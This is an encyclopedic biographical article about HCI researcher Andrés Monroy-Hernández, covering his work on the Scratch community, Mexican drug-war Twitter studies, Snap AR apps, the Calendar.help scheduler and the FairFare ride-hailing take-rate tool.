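# Andrés Monroy-Hernández: career and research, from the Scratch online community to human-centered AI at Princeton

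## Education in Mexico and a career at MIT, Microsoft, Snap and Princeton

Andrés Monroy-Hernández is a Mexican computer scientist and an associate professor at Princeton University, where he co-leads the Human-Computer Interaction Lab. As a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he built the online community of Scratch, a programming language for children. He earned his master's degree at MIT in 2007 and his doctorate in 2012. He worked at Microsoft Research until 2017 and at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, until 2021, and has taught at Princeton since then.

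His field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. It also covers how technology shapes people's experiences, according to Princeton University's *Human-Computer Interaction* page. Within HCI he works mostly on social computing, the study and design of systems that many people use to interact with one another. His usual example is Wikipedia. In an interview with Auslander (2020), *Helping users express themselves is key to technological adoption*, he said that few people could have imagined strangers writing the world's largest encyclopedia together, and that it happened partly because the software let them contribute in small edits.

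Human-centered AI, a term that recurs in his work, is AI research that starts from what the people who use a system or are affected by it need, understand and control. Another recurring term is "human in the loop", a person who does or checks part of a task that software otherwise performs, as in Calendar.help, a meeting scheduler he helped build at Microsoft.

### Monterrey and MIT

His parents belonged to an organization that helped workers at U.S. car factories in northern Mexico form unions. He told Princeton Alumni Weekly that this upbringing probably influenced his research on gig platforms such as Uber and Lyft, whose software assigns individual jobs and sets their prices.

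He took his bachelor's degree at the Tecnológico de Monterrey, but sources differ on the subject. In a biography he wrote while still a doctoral student, published in *Empowering Kids to Create and Share Programmable Media* (Monroy-Hernández and Resnick, 2015), he listed electronic systems engineering. *Social computing researcher views code as an engine for change* (Sharlach, 2021), an interview for Princeton's engineering school, lists computer engineering, and the announcement of Princeton University's *CITP Seminar* that September lists electronics engineering. His own early account is probably the most reliable.

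He worked in the software industry and at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico before he joined the MIT Media Lab. He held a Samsung fellowship there and studied under Mitchel Resnick, whose research group developed Scratch. He told Sharlach that the growth of the Scratch community during his master's program convinced him to stay for the doctorate.

At MIT he also co-founded Sana, a mobile health application that began as a student project. It gives people in places with few doctors access to expert medical knowledge. *Andrés Monroy*, a prize citation from Innovators Under 35, credits Sana with bringing accurate diagnoses to hundreds of people in several developing countries.

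### Microsoft Research and the Mexican drug war

Monroy-Hernández spent a decade in industrial research before joining Princeton, according to his official university biography, *Andrés Monroy-Hernández*. That puts his start at Microsoft in 2011 or 2012, around the end of his doctorate. He was on the leadership team of FUSE Labs (Future Social Experiences), a group within Microsoft Research. In the same years he was affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society, according to his profile at Global Voices, a site where he wrote about events in Mexico. He was also an affiliate professor of communication at the University of Washington, according to the Great Transition Initiative's *Andrés Monroy-Hernández* page.

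His best-documented research from the start of this period is about Mexico. Between 2006 and 2011, the war among the country's drug cartels, and between the cartels and the state, killed more than 60,000 people. The cartels also dictated what local newspapers could print, and one paper in Saltillo told its readers that it had to leave things out because of threats to its staff. People turned to Twitter to warn each other of shootings. For *The New War Correspondents*, Monroy-Hernández, De Choudhury and colleagues (2013) collected all 609,744 public tweets that carried one of four hashtags, for Monterrey, Reynosa, Saltillo and Veracruz, from August 2010 to November 2011. In the Monterrey tweets, the most common kind of word was the name of a place in the city, followed by words for gunfire. Half of the people who used the Monterrey hashtag did so only once, while nine posted more than a thousand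 times each.

The main finding is that a few of these heavy users acted as what the researchers called curators, gathering reports from others, checking them as best they could and passing them on. Four curators in Monterrey had 115,678 followers between them, almost three times as many as the state governor, though the sum may count one reader several times. One of the four was a civic organization with staff and offices. The other three presented themselves as women, mostly under pseudonyms. One said she spent about 15 hours a day on curating and compared herself to a war correspondent. The researchers approached a dozen curators and only four replied, so the paper has little evidence about their motives, but it does show how little they trusted one another. Asked how she recognized a reliable report, one curator answered that "you use your instincts."

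Mistaken reports could have serious consequences. *Narcotweets* (Monroy-Hernández, Kiciman and colleagues, 2015), a shorter paper on the same cities and months, reconstructed a case from Veracruz. At 11:56 a.m. on August 25, 2011, someone tweeted that an armed group had taken five children from a school. The governor denied it on Twitter within four minutes, but dozens of parents were soon rushing to fetch their children, and traffic jammed. The authorities arrested two people on charges of terrorism. After protests, the state released them, then passed a law against spreading false information that might cause panic. The cartels were a worse danger to people who posted. In Nuevo Laredo, a city near Reynosa, two tortured bodies were found with a placard threatening "internet busybodies."

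A curator in this position needs to know whether a report is true, but asking its author for a name puts that author at risk. Monroy-Hernández and colleagues therefore suggested that designers build software to show how the people posting the same report are connected. A report posted by people who all follow one another may be a single rumor going around, while one posted by people with no ties has something like independent witnesses. The researchers did not build or test this idea in the study.

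In a follow-up, *"Narco" Emotions*, first presented at a conference in 2014, De Choudhury, Monroy-Hernández and Mark (2015) analyzed about 3.1 million tweets about the same four cities from August 2010 to December 2012. Although violence held steady or rose, the tweets became less negative, more emotionally intense and more dominant in tone. The researchers interpreted this combination as a sign of desensitization, the numbing that psychologists find in people who live with violence for a long time, but said the data could not establish a cause. They also selected tweets by city hashtag, because fewer than one percent carried a location, so they could not be sure that the writers lived in those cities.

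*MIT Technology Review* named him to the Latin American edition of its Innovators Under 35 list for his drug-war research, though the citation also covers Scratch and Sana. CNET named him one of the most influential Latinos in technology, and in 2012 the *Boston Business Journal* named him one of the city's emerging leaders. His papers have won best-paper awards at four of the main conferences in and around his field. He co-chaired one of these conferences, on computer-supported cooperative work, in 2018.

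### Snap Research

Monroy-Hernández moved to Snap in 2017, where he founded and managed the company's HCI research team. Much of the team's work used augmented reality (AR), which lays digital images over a camera's live view. He told Auslander that most of what people do on a phone is based on the other person being somewhere else, and that his group wanted to make things for people in the same room. When the pandemic began, they wondered whether to drop the idea, but kept it because families and roommates were still face to face all day and looking for things to do together.

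The outcome was Project IRL, short for "in real life," a set of five AR apps for phones. Dagan, Cárdenas Gasca and colleagues (2022, *Project IRL*) built each app around what they call an enabler, a physical thing that the camera recognizes and the players focus on. Ella Dagan of the University of California, Santa Cruz, was the first of seven authors, and Monroy-Hernández was the last.

| App | Phones | Enabler | What the players do |
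|---|---|---|---|
| Face It | One, passed around | Face | Make the face the app calls for before time runs out, then hand the phone on |
| Feeture Films | One, shared | Feet | A parent and child act out a story with their feet, which appear as sock puppets |
| Treasure Treat | One | Dog | The owner coaxes the dog into virtual coins on the floor |
| Milky Way | One each, plus a TV or laptop | Video on the screen | Compete to beam up cows from a virtual planet |
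| Freezing Frenzy | One each | Whole body | Chase each other and cover the opponent in virtual ice |

The researchers tested the apps over video calls. Participants, nearly all in pairs, played at home for up to about 20 minutes with the researchers' cameras and microphones off, and then gave an interview. The study had 101 participants, including ten dogs.

The number of phones made a big difference to how people interacted. When two people shared one, they had to move close together and talk. Parents and children using Feeture Films discussed who would hold the phone and how to fit their feet into the picture, and one parent added a finger to the story as an extra character and tickled the child with it. When players of Milky Way had a phone each, they sometimes got in one another's way in front of the laptop, which one of them considered part of the fun. These observations come from a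 single session with a new toy, and nobody played an ordinary game for comparison, so the study doesn't show whether AR brings people together any better than an ordinary game would.

Significant Otter, the other Snap project that Princeton lists among his creations, is for couples who are apart. Aupperlee (2021), in *Significant Otter Helps Couples Communicate From the Heart*, credits it to researchers at Snap and Carnegie Mellon University, including Fannie Liu, who earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before joining Snap. It runs on the Apple Watch and iPhone and uses biosignals such as heart rate to suggest small animated otters that one partner can send to the other.

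Heart rate can show that someone is worked up, but not whether they are excited or angry. The app therefore compares the wearer's pulse with their usual range and offers a handful of matching otters (excited and angry at a high rate, calm and sad at a low one). The wearer picks one or sends nothing. In spring 2020 the team gave the app to 20 couples for a month. It offered random otters for the first two weeks, then chose them based on heart rate, movement and time of day for the last two.

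Thirty of the 40 participants preferred the second version. They found it easier to choose an otter and felt that their partner's otters were more honest because data backed them. But they did not use it more. The daily average was 1.66 otters in the second week and 1.54 in the fourth. Every couple got the versions in the same order, with sensing presented as an update, which may explain some of the preference. A few participants disliked having a watch suggest what they felt.

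### Princeton

Monroy-Hernández came to Princeton as an assistant professor in fall 2021 and founded the HCI Lab. He became an associate professor between July and November 2025. His Princeton Engineering page lists his research interests as social computing systems and the future of work.

He now runs the lab with other faculty. The other core faculty on Princeton HCI's *People* page are Parastoo Abtahi, who works on augmented reality; Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computational social scientist; Janet Vertesi, who studies data practices and privacy; and Maryam Hedayati, who teaches data visualization. Four more Princeton computer scientists are affiliates, and their specialties range from computer graphics to algorithmic decision-making. Two of the postdoctoral researchers, Sohyeon Hwang and Samantha Dalal, work in social computing, as he does.

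He also has associated posts at the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the Keller Center for Innovation, the DeCenter, Princeton's center for research on decentralized technology, and the university's programs in cognitive science and Latin American studies. In March 2024 CITP and the DeCenter brought together scholars, engineers and administrators of social networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky, which aim to spread control beyond a single company. He wrote up the meeting in *Five Themes Discussed at Princeton's Workshop on Decentralized Social Media*. From October 2022 to April 2025 he was a principal investigator on a National Science Foundation project called Designing Trans Technologies. Outside the university he sits on the board of Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that supports people in distress by text message.

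His undergraduate seminar, Designing the Future of Work, pairs students with labor organizations. He told Tomlinson (2025), in *Students Partner on Tech Projects Designed to Help Workers*, that a gig worker has no human boss: "your boss is the algorithm." Ten students took the course in spring 2025. One team worked with an African cooperative of people who label data and moderate content for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. After talking to technology executives, the team concluded that the cooperative would have to market itself on its members' experience and the quality of their work. Another team reviewed legal cases of drivers whom Uber and Lyft had removed, to help a drivers' union in Washington state judge which challenges were likely to succeed. The third built tools that track changes on the websites of government agencies such as the Department of Labor.

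Much of the lab's current research is on similar topics. Princeton HCI features seven papers from 2026 on its front page, and he is an author of four. Two of those are about tools for ride-hailing drivers and their organizers, including FairFare, which collects data on fares. Another is about community-run social media, and the fourth presents Bonsai, a system for personalized social media feeds. The other three papers come from Abtahi's side of the lab and are about augmented reality (AR), gesture and robots. Monroy-Hernández also teaches a course on building AR applications for people who are together in person, and his team is developing Capybara, a social AR app in which children create their own virtual characters.

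## The Scratch online community and its studies of remixing and credit

Children program in Scratch by snapping blocks together instead of typing commands. A short stack of blocks might move a picture of a cat ten steps whenever someone presses the right arrow key. Resnick's group, Lifelong Kindergarten, made the language. Monroy-Hernández conceived and led the development of the website where children share what they make with it. He told Sharlach that the online community was his "main contribution" to a larger project. He and Resnick list a core team of twelve for Scratch and its website, including themselves.

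The website ran on ScratchR, a platform he created for his master's thesis, *ScratchR* (Monroy-Hernández, 2007). Children made projects in a desktop program and uploaded them to the site. Any other member could download a project's source (the blocks, images and sounds), change it and upload the result as a remix. While the site was still in testing, he explained in a short paper, also called *ScratchR* (Monroy-Hernández, 2007), that both the platform and the project files recorded this activity. The software could therefore trace a remix back to the project it came from.

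He wanted children to learn the way professional programmers often do, by building on other people's code. Every project came with a Creative Commons license that allows this reuse, and the name Scratch refers to how hip-hop DJs mix records.

One early group of members called itself Mesh Inc. A 15-year-old British girl had posted animated characters for anyone to use, and a 10-year-old girl invited her to contribute to a "miniature company" that made games. When the younger girl could not get her characters to jump, a 14-year-old boy in New Jersey fixed the game within a day and posted the new version, which she then built on. Children from Ireland and Russia joined later, and other members started their own companies.

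The beta version went online on March 4, 2007, with 20 members, all participants in a Scratch workshop. The site officially launched on May 14, and within hours it had so many visitors that it went down several times. By December 9 it had 53,639 members, about a fifth of whom had contributed content. By the time of his doctoral thesis, *Designing for remixing* (Monroy-Hernández, 2012), the site had more than a million members and two million projects.

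The community has grown about a hundredfold since then. According to MIT Media Lab's *Scratch Online Community* page, more than 100 million people had joined by 2023. The Scratch Foundation's annual report, *2024 @ Scratch*, counts 21.5 million new users that year. The foundation's page *Helping kids everywhere create what they imagine* now gives a total of over 150 million young people, which includes everyone who has ever used Scratch. Tens of millions use it in a given year.

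### Attribution and credit

Children began complaining about copying before the site had officially opened. In one of the first complaints, a 13-year-old boy wrote that another member had changed the background of his game and called it "her creation." A 16-year-old suggested marking each downloaded file with its creator's name. The site's administrators did something similar by having the software add a line under every remix with links to the original project and its author.

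Members welcomed the change. One had just apologized for not knowing how to add a credit when he noticed the new line and wrote, "never mind it did it for me. cool!" But complaints continued, sometimes from people the software had already credited. "You need to give me Pumaboy credit for this wonderful game," one of them told a remixer.

*Computers Can't Give Credit* (Monroy-Hernández, Hill and colleagues, 2011) explained this by distinguishing attribution, a source line that the software adds, from credit, an acknowledgment that the remixer writes. Benjamin Mako Hill, the second author, was also at MIT and worked with Monroy-Hernández on several later studies of Scratch.

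The researchers analyzed 932 remixes that the original projects' creators had viewed. Two coders who did not know the study's hypotheses sorted the creators' comments into positive, neutral and negative. An accusation of plagiarism counted as negative unless the comment was otherwise positive, and creators who left no comment counted as silent.

Reactions before and after the change did not differ significantly (p = 0.27). If the source line had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 27 percent of the time.

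About 30 percent of remixers credited the original author in the project's description, and the source line did not significantly change that share. When remixers did give written credit, though, 31 percent of original authors reacted positively, compared with 16 percent when they did not. This was mainly because fewer authors stayed silent, 49 percent with credit compared with 62 percent without it. Credit seems to have done little to calm angry authors, since negative reactions were almost as common with it (14 percent) as without it (16 percent).

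To find out why credit mattered, the researchers interviewed twelve children and teenagers, nine of them Scratch members, and showed them made-up cases of remixing. Most preferred credit from a person because it showed that someone had cared enough to write it. A 9-year-old dismissed the automatic line because the remixer "didn't put that, it always says that." A 10-year-old liked written credit because "you can say 'thank you' and things like that." They still found the automatic line useful for its link to the original and as a backup when a remixer forgot to give credit. Two suggested that administrators could settle a dispute by adding a credit to the remixer's notes. This might have satisfied the original author, but only because the credit would have seemed to come from the remixer.

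The researchers did not assign credit at random, so it may not have caused the warmer reactions. A remixer who writes a thank-you may also be friendlier in general, or may have made a better remix. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the original author's age and gender and the project's complexity, but none of these measures friendliness. Fifty-eight percent of authors left no comment, so their opinions are unknown. The before-and-after comparison is also uncertain, because remixers who knew that the site would name their source may have posted fewer exact copies. Monroy-Hernández and colleagues called their statistical results "largely tentative." Interviews with twelve young people support these results, but the sample is not representative.

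The researchers suggested that the software could identify the likely source and prompt the remixer to write a credit for its author. In response to the findings, the Scratch team revised the site's license page to encourage members to write credits in their project notes.

### Which projects attract remixes, and how members rate them

In *The Remixing Dilemma*, Hill and Monroy-Hernández asked which projects attract remixes and how much the remixers change. They followed 536,245 projects, shared over one year, nearly all of it in 2010, for a year each. Only about 7 percent were remixed in that time. They measured a remix's originality by the fewest block changes needed to turn the original code into the remix, so new drawings or music did not count.

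Projects that were already remixes had 2.2 times the odds of being remixed at least once, compared with otherwise similar projects. But people who remixed them changed fewer blocks, an estimated 24 on average, against 41 for projects that were not remixes. This may be because a project that several people have already worked on needs fewer changes. The researchers doubted that this difference in originality was large enough to matter in practice.

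The same pattern appeared more weakly with well-known authors. A new project was slightly more likely to be remixed if its author's earlier projects had received more views, though it did not attract a larger number of remixes. Remixers changed an estimated 32 blocks when the author's earlier projects had 3,652 views and 44 when they had none. Hill and Monroy-Hernández had predicted the smaller changes because they thought people who remix a famous work want others to recognize it.

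The chance that a project would be remixed rose with its number of blocks, leveling off only among the most complex 5 percent or so. The researchers had expected moderately complex projects to attract the most remixes, and those remixes to be the least original. Remixes of more complex projects also changed more blocks, from an estimated 21 for a project with 3 blocks to 81 for a project with 211. Relative to the project's size, though, the change was far smaller for the larger project.

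The dilemma in the title is that a site could encourage remixing by drawing attention to famous authors and to remixes of remixes, but might get shallower remixes as a result. Scratch had tried something similar. The team added a front-page section on what the community was remixing, according to *Designing for Remix*, the MIT Center for Civic Media's notes on a talk by Monroy-Hernández. Members responded with contests and with chains in which each person remixed a project and passed it on. The study compared projects on a single site and did not test any such feature. The researchers said that only experiments could confirm what a design change would do.

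In *The Cost of Collaboration for Code and Art*, Hill and Monroy-Hernández (2013) next asked whether people like remixes as much as projects by a single author. They used 1,271,085 projects from the site's first four years and measured quality by the number of "loveits," Scratch's version of likes, that a project received in its first year. More than 80 percent of projects received none, so the averages are below one loveit.

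Most remixes did worse than comparable original projects, and the gap was widest for those with many images and sounds.

| Images and sounds in the project | Estimated loveits, remix | Estimated loveits, original project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 44 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

As code grew more complex, by contrast, the gap between remixes and original projects narrowed slightly, but remixes with a typical number of images and sounds still scored lower however much code they had. In one example, a 13-year-old turned another boy's tool for designing game levels into a full game, which received more loveits than the original. An adult who recolored an 11-year-old's *Star Wars* animation and replaced some of its graphics received no loveits.

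These results fit the common view that collaboration works better for software than for art. One explanation the researchers offered is that Scratch makes it easier to add a separate piece of code than to add art that matches what is already there. But they measured how much code and art each remix contained, not which of the two the remixer had worked on, so a remix full of drawings counted as heavy in art even if the child had added only code. A remix may also compete with its original for attention, although the pattern held when the researchers accounted for views.

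Hill and Monroy-Hernández pointed out that low ratings may not matter much on a site meant for learning. Both later worked on a study of what children gain from remixing, which used more than 2.4 million projects by over a million members. In that study, *Remixing as a Pathway to Computational Thinking* (2016), Dasgupta, Hale and colleagues found that members who remixed more also used a wider range of programming commands, even after accounting for how many projects they had. In the team's summary, *Studying the relationship between remixing & learning*, the Community Data Science Collective cautions that using a command does not prove that a child understands it.

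### Running the community

By late 2011, members were uploading close to 1,500 projects a day. In the blog post *Supporting an Online Community for Kids* (andresmh, 2011), Monroy-Hernández estimated that more than half of the technical work on the site had gone into reducing abuse, helping moderators and dealing with performance problems. The team had found most of this work hard to predict.

Moderators could quickly delete clearly inappropriate posts. They spent more of their time on posts that were acceptable in one context but not in another, on popular members who both helped and harmed the community, and on personal quarrels. Monroy-Hernández thought no software could settle these cases, though good tools could help moderators deal with them sooner.

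Monroy-Hernández wrote that "a little bit of drama is healthy" and that commercial sites for children sometimes clean things up so thoroughly that they lose their authenticity. Some of his colleagues on the Scratch team wanted the discussion forums to stay on the subject of Scratch, while he wanted members to talk about almost anything because it helped them form bonds. He compared an online community to a party that needs hosts. At first he made sure that every forum thread got an answer, and the team spent much of its time commenting on children's projects. As the site grew, they could no longer give every project that attention.

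Some children never accepted the rule that anyone could reuse their work, and a few left for other sites, such as the art community DeviantArt. In a talk that the MIT Center for Civic Media wrote up, Monroy-Hernández said he was still unsure what to do about this. He wondered what would happen if Scratch offered other licenses, but openness was part of the site's purpose.

Monroy-Hernández told Sharlach that Scratch was where he first saw the tensions, from harassment to moderation, that arise when a great many people share an online space. Scratch also got him interested in what he calls socio-technical design, the idea that a technology has to suit the particular community it is for. He and his colleagues had drawn a similar lesson from the automatic source line, arguing that designers should work closely with users and keep revising their designs instead of handing users solutions. That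 involves more than asking users what they want. A member had suggested a feature much like the source line, and others praised it when it appeared, but the team learned how little it had changed only by studying how authors reacted to actual remixes.

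## Workers and algorithms in meeting scheduling and ride-hailing

Monroy-Hernández connects his research on gig platforms with Calendar.help, the Microsoft meeting scheduler. Both involve software that passes work to people when it cannot do the job alone. The Microsoft team could choose how to treat those people, whereas Uber and Lyft set the terms for ride-hailing drivers. At Princeton, he has helped drivers' unions find out what those terms are.

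### Calendar.help

The project began in February 2015, according to Microsoft's *Calendar.help* page. Subscribers arranged a meeting by copying an assistant called Cal on an email. Monroy-Hernández told Sharlach that the team knew full automation would not work, because other companies had tried it and failed. He was the last of eight authors on the paper about the system, *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017).

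Suppose Bob emails Alice to suggest meeting next week and copies Cal. The software first tries to handle each step itself, such as deciding whether the email is about a new or existing meeting. If it has no method for a step, or its confidence is low, it sends the step to a worker as a microtask, a small job with a single question. The worker sees Bob's email on one side of the screen and the possible answers on the other.

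Cal then emails Alice a list of times when Bob is free. If she replies that Wednesday at nine works, the software or a worker matches her answer to one of those times, and Cal sends the invitation. If she rejects all the times or never replies, or if a worker clicks "I can't answer," the whole case goes to an expert as a macrotask. The expert reads the full exchange, checks Bob's calendar and decides what to do next.

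In practice the same small staff did both kinds of work, and the software did little of it. In 73 percent of cases, a simple program tested on past replies identified exactly which times an invitee had accepted, a rate too low for a service that books real meetings. Most of the progress came from turning expert work into microtasks. In the first trial, six freelancers did everything by hand for 11 busy professionals. When the team noticed a common request, such as asking an invitee for a phone number, they made it a fixed step.

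The last field study ran from April to August 2016 at a technology company with about 100,000 employees. The 178 users made 1,894 requests, and 1,626 of them ended in a meeting. That is 86 percent, although the figure printed in the paper is 82. Most of the other requests were tests or came from recruiters writing to people who may not have wanted a new job. Eighty-three people made only one request, and the ten heaviest users scheduled 1,016 meetings.

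The 39 percent of requests that never needed an expert took an average of 2.6 minutes of staff time each, and the other 61 percent took 19.3 minutes. The average for all requests was therefore about 12.8 minutes. One user estimated that Cal saved three to five minutes per meeting, so the staff may have spent roughly three times as long on a meeting as the organizer saved.

That estimate is one user's guess. The same user thought Cal could save two to three hours a week, but at five minutes saved per meeting, even two hours would take 24 meetings, and the heaviest user in the last study averaged 13. Some users were most grateful that Cal chased people who did not reply, which is hard to measure in minutes. The service could also make economic sense if the organizer's time cost far more than the staff's. Still, it would have been expensive to offer widely unless the software took over much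 more of the work.

Invitees gained less than organizers because they still had to check their own calendars and write back. One job candidate complained that Cal was pushy. Many invitees thought Cal was a real person, and one user called Cal his colleague to avoid seeming more important than the people he was meeting. Cranshaw and colleagues acknowledged that users never knew exactly who or what was answering them. The researchers were also unsure whether full automation was desirable, because workers sometimes helped in ways nobody had asked for. One worker, for example, told a user about a typo in her email signature.

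Monroy-Hernández left Microsoft in 2017, and the company's Outlook team developed the service further. In *Meet your Scheduler*, which announced a preview, Valdez (2019) wrote that AI would handle most requests and support staff would resolve the rest. Microsoft launched Scheduler in June 2021 at $10 per user per month. Its staff could read the email conversation from the point where the assistant joined. Practical 365's *Delegate Meeting Coordination to Cortana* described this as a privacy problem.

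Microsoft retired Scheduler on September 1, 2023, without giving a reason. In *Microsoft to Close Cortana Scheduler Service*, Office 365 for IT Pros (2022) guessed that too few customers thought it was worth the price.

### Why he left industry

By the time he joined Princeton, Monroy-Hernández had become uneasy about how platforms such as Uber and Instacart used the human in the loop, which he told Sharlach had turned into a "dystopian version" of his original idea. The staff in the last Calendar.help study worked shifts for hourly wages well above the minimum, with benefits, whereas gig platforms pay by the job. Many drivers also know someone whom a platform removed for reasons that were never clear.

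He said he had returned to academia because problems like these did not seem a good fit for any company. He wanted worker-owned or cooperative versions of these services, built on technology that the public owns collectively. He did not explain why companies seemed a poor fit, but a company that depends on its share of each fare has little reason to build such a service. He pointed out that academic research had already led to things everyone uses, such as the internet and the web browser.

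He also cited the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argues that laws, norms, markets and code together shape society. Monroy-Hernández concluded that anyone who wants to change society has to work on all four. His best-known project on gig work, FairFare, combined code with a campaign for a law.

### FairFare

FairFare came out of the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a group based in Princeton's HCI program that helps gig workers investigate the software that manages them. According to *Gigbox*, a Mozilla Foundation profile of the group, the observatory grew out of work by the researchers Dana Calacci and Danny Spitzberg, and Samantha Dalal joined them later. Monroy-Hernández, FairFare's principal investigator, said in CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare* that he values the observatory because it puts support for worker organizations ahead of traditional academic research.

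The researchers began working with a drivers' union, Colorado Independent Drivers United, in June 2023. A bill the union supported, which would have made the platforms disclose more about pay, had failed that year. Some organizers blamed the failure on their lack of data, according to *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025). Lobbyists for the platforms could cite internal figures, while the union had anecdotes and screenshots. An organizer suggested measuring the take rate, the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps.

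The researchers first proposed putting a QR code in each car so that passengers could report what they had paid. Drivers objected that passenger complaints might get them removed from the platform. The team then looked for a method that did not involve passengers and found that Argyle, a company that retrieves pay records for gig workers, could supply both the rider's price and the driver's pay. They checked its data by taking rides with a colleague who drove for Uber. Lyft's records did not include the rider's price, so FairFare measured only Uber's take rate.

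A driver opens FairFare in a web browser, optionally names a union or other group, and agrees to share data with the researchers. The driver then links an Uber account through Argyle, which retrieves past rides and adds new ones each day. After answering a short survey, the driver sees the average, highest and lowest take rates on those rides. The union received reports on the pooled data. The researchers store names separately from trip records, and drivers can have their data deleted. Drivers still have to trust Argyle, and Uber could use a subpoena to find out who took part.

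The formula is:

Take rate = platform fees ÷ (rider's price − tips) × 100

If a rider pays $20, of which the driver gets $14 and Uber keeps $6, the take rate is 30 percent. Adding a $3 tip doesn't change the rate, because the formula subtracts the tip.

Real fares can also include taxes, toll refunds, bonuses and reimbursements, which Calacci and colleagues leave out. For platform fees, they use the amount listed under that name in the driver's records. On an average ride, the customer paid $24.71, Uber's fee was $7.44 and the driver's base pay was $13.60. Base pay was 55 percent of the price, or 62 percent after subtracting the average tip of $2.82, if the price includes it. A 30 percent take rate therefore does not mean that the driver gets the other 70 percent. An appendix gives the average price of the same rides as $17.99, which is probably a mistake because it is less than the fee and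 base pay combined.

A ride-hailing company's take rate can depend more on how it is defined than on the data. In *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'*, NELP (2025), a workers' advocacy group, reproduced a statement in which Uber put its own share at 17 percent and the driver's at 45 percent. Uber attributed the other 38 percent to taxes and operating expenses. If the take rate includes all the money that did not reach the driver, it is 55 percent.

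### What the data showed

Forty-five drivers contributed data on 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. The platform's share, or take rate, averaged about 30 percent. Schwarz (2025) reports in *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* that this was lower than the drivers and their union had expected. In the survey, drivers had guessed 55 percent on average and considered 21 percent fair. The average take rate fell from a peak of about 44 percent around 2021 and 2022 to about 24 percent in 2024. Rates on single rides ranged from about 10 percent to 80 percent. Dalal told Schwarz that drivers find it hard to establish a stable routine when they cannot predict how much the platform will take.

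Calacci and colleagues also concluded that Uber keeps a larger share of the fare on airport rides and on rides with surge pricing, when it charges more because demand is high. They based this on the most common take rate in each group, but the average rates give it much less support. Uber's average take rate was 30.6 percent on surge rides and 29.9 percent on other rides, and 29.0 percent on airport rides and 30.1 percent on the rest. Describing early results, Dalal told More Perfect Union, a progressive news organization, that the most common rate was about 53 percent with surge pricing and 46 percent without it. In the paper, those figures are 39 and 27 percent.

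All the drivers were volunteers, and the union recruited them through its email list, a WhatsApp group and visits to the airport. Drivers who suspect that Uber underpays them may be more likely to sign up, and organizers said others were too wary to join. Their opinions cannot change Uber's records, but these 45 people may not drive at typical times or in typical places. Still, the result resembles what other researchers have found with more drivers. In the rest of the United States, 440 FairFare users had an average take rate of 28 percent over 758,409 rides. A study of 258 British drivers, which the University of Oxford publicized, found that Uber's commission had risen from about 25 percent to 29 percent.

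A bigger concern is that the researchers removed rides with a negative take rate, which raises the average. Uber lost money on these rides, for example because the rider had a discount. An Uber executive told Colorado legislators in March 2026 that about a quarter of its rides there lose money, according to *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* by TSS Colorado (2026). If a similar share of the FairFare rides had negative take rates, including them would bring the average noticeably below 30 percent. But Uber may have been counting costs such as insurance, in which case many of its loss-making rides would still have a positive take rate in FairFare.

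In response to a Columbia Business School study that found Uber kept more than half of some fares, the company said it had kept an average of 21 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Uber also tells drivers that the commercial insurance it has to buy is a fast-growing part of fares.

### The Colorado transparency law

Colorado's governor signed the transparency law, Senate Bill 24-75, on June 5, 2024. After each trip, platforms must show the driver, on a single screen, what the rider paid before tips and what the driver received. Platforms must also show riders the driver's share. Drivers can use the two numbers to calculate the platform's take rate, which the law does not mention.

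Calacci and colleagues conclude that FairFare's data "directly influenced language" in the law, but elsewhere in the paper they write more cautiously that they cannot trace specific phrases to the data. Their evidence is a 45-minute interview with two union organizers, who said the research gave them a clearer idea of what to argue about and what would persuade lawmakers. The researchers warned that the answers were probably more favorable because the organizers hoped to keep working with them and one of the researchers was a part-time organizer for the same union.

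FairFare could have influenced the law, since the union had its first FairFare report in October 2023, before the 2024 legislative session. But the union had already tried to pass a similar bill without FairFare, and Westword, a Denver newspaper, credits years of advocacy by drivers. In a letter published by the state's labor department (CDLE, 2024), the bill's sponsors described negotiating directly with Uber and Lyft, alongside the union and its allies. FairFare probably helped the organizers prepare for those talks, but there is no good evidence that the law would have failed or looked different without it.

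The data may have helped organizers mainly through extreme cases. They valued the rides with take rates of 80 percent or more, which supported what drivers had been saying, and found the average less useful, as it was lower than they expected. Calacci and colleagues observed that when the numbers did not support the organizers' arguments, the organizers looked for ways to produce data that did.

Uber had taken part in the legislative process, but it sued three weeks before the main provisions took effect on February 1, 2025, arguing that they violated its right to free speech. A federal judge refused to block them, Colorado Politics (2025) reported. Uber settled with the state that November on undisclosed terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025). In the meantime, it had stopped letting riders tip during a trip and stopped letting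 some drivers choose the areas they work in. Uber attributed the second change to the new rules, but many drivers considered it retaliation, according to OnLabor's *The untapped potential of rideshare take rate disclosure requirements*.

Disclosure did not limit what Uber could keep. In *House Bill 26-1273* (2026), two Colorado representatives proposed capping the take rate at 20 percent. Their definition of the take rate included money that a platform keeps for taxes and operating costs, which made the cap much stricter than a 20 percent cap based on FairFare's formula. To justify the bill, its opening section cites only "anecdotal reports" of take rates of 60 and 70 percent, even though FairFare had by then collected data on millions of rides.

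Uber and Lyft replied that state requirements, including insurance, already cost them more than 20 percent of each ride. Uber said it would have to double its prices, which would leave drivers with fewer customers. Opponents also cited research on Seattle, where the city required higher pay but drivers then earned less because demand fell and more drivers competed for rides. A Senate committee rejected the bill six to three on May 12, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1273* (2026).

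By December 2025, FairFare had data on four million rides from more than 1,000 accounts. Drivers had also found it useful for compensation claims in Seattle, where drivers wrongly removed from a platform can claim compensation if they show what they earned each day for the 12 weeks before. Schwarz reports that unions and drivers used to find these records hard to collect, and that FairFare can now print them as a report. This is probably its most clear-cut benefit, because a claim depends on one driver's own records, so it doesn't matter whether FairFare's sample represents all drivers. Monroy-Hernández hopes that platforms will eventually share their data voluntarily and make FairFare unnecessary.

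### Platforms that workers own

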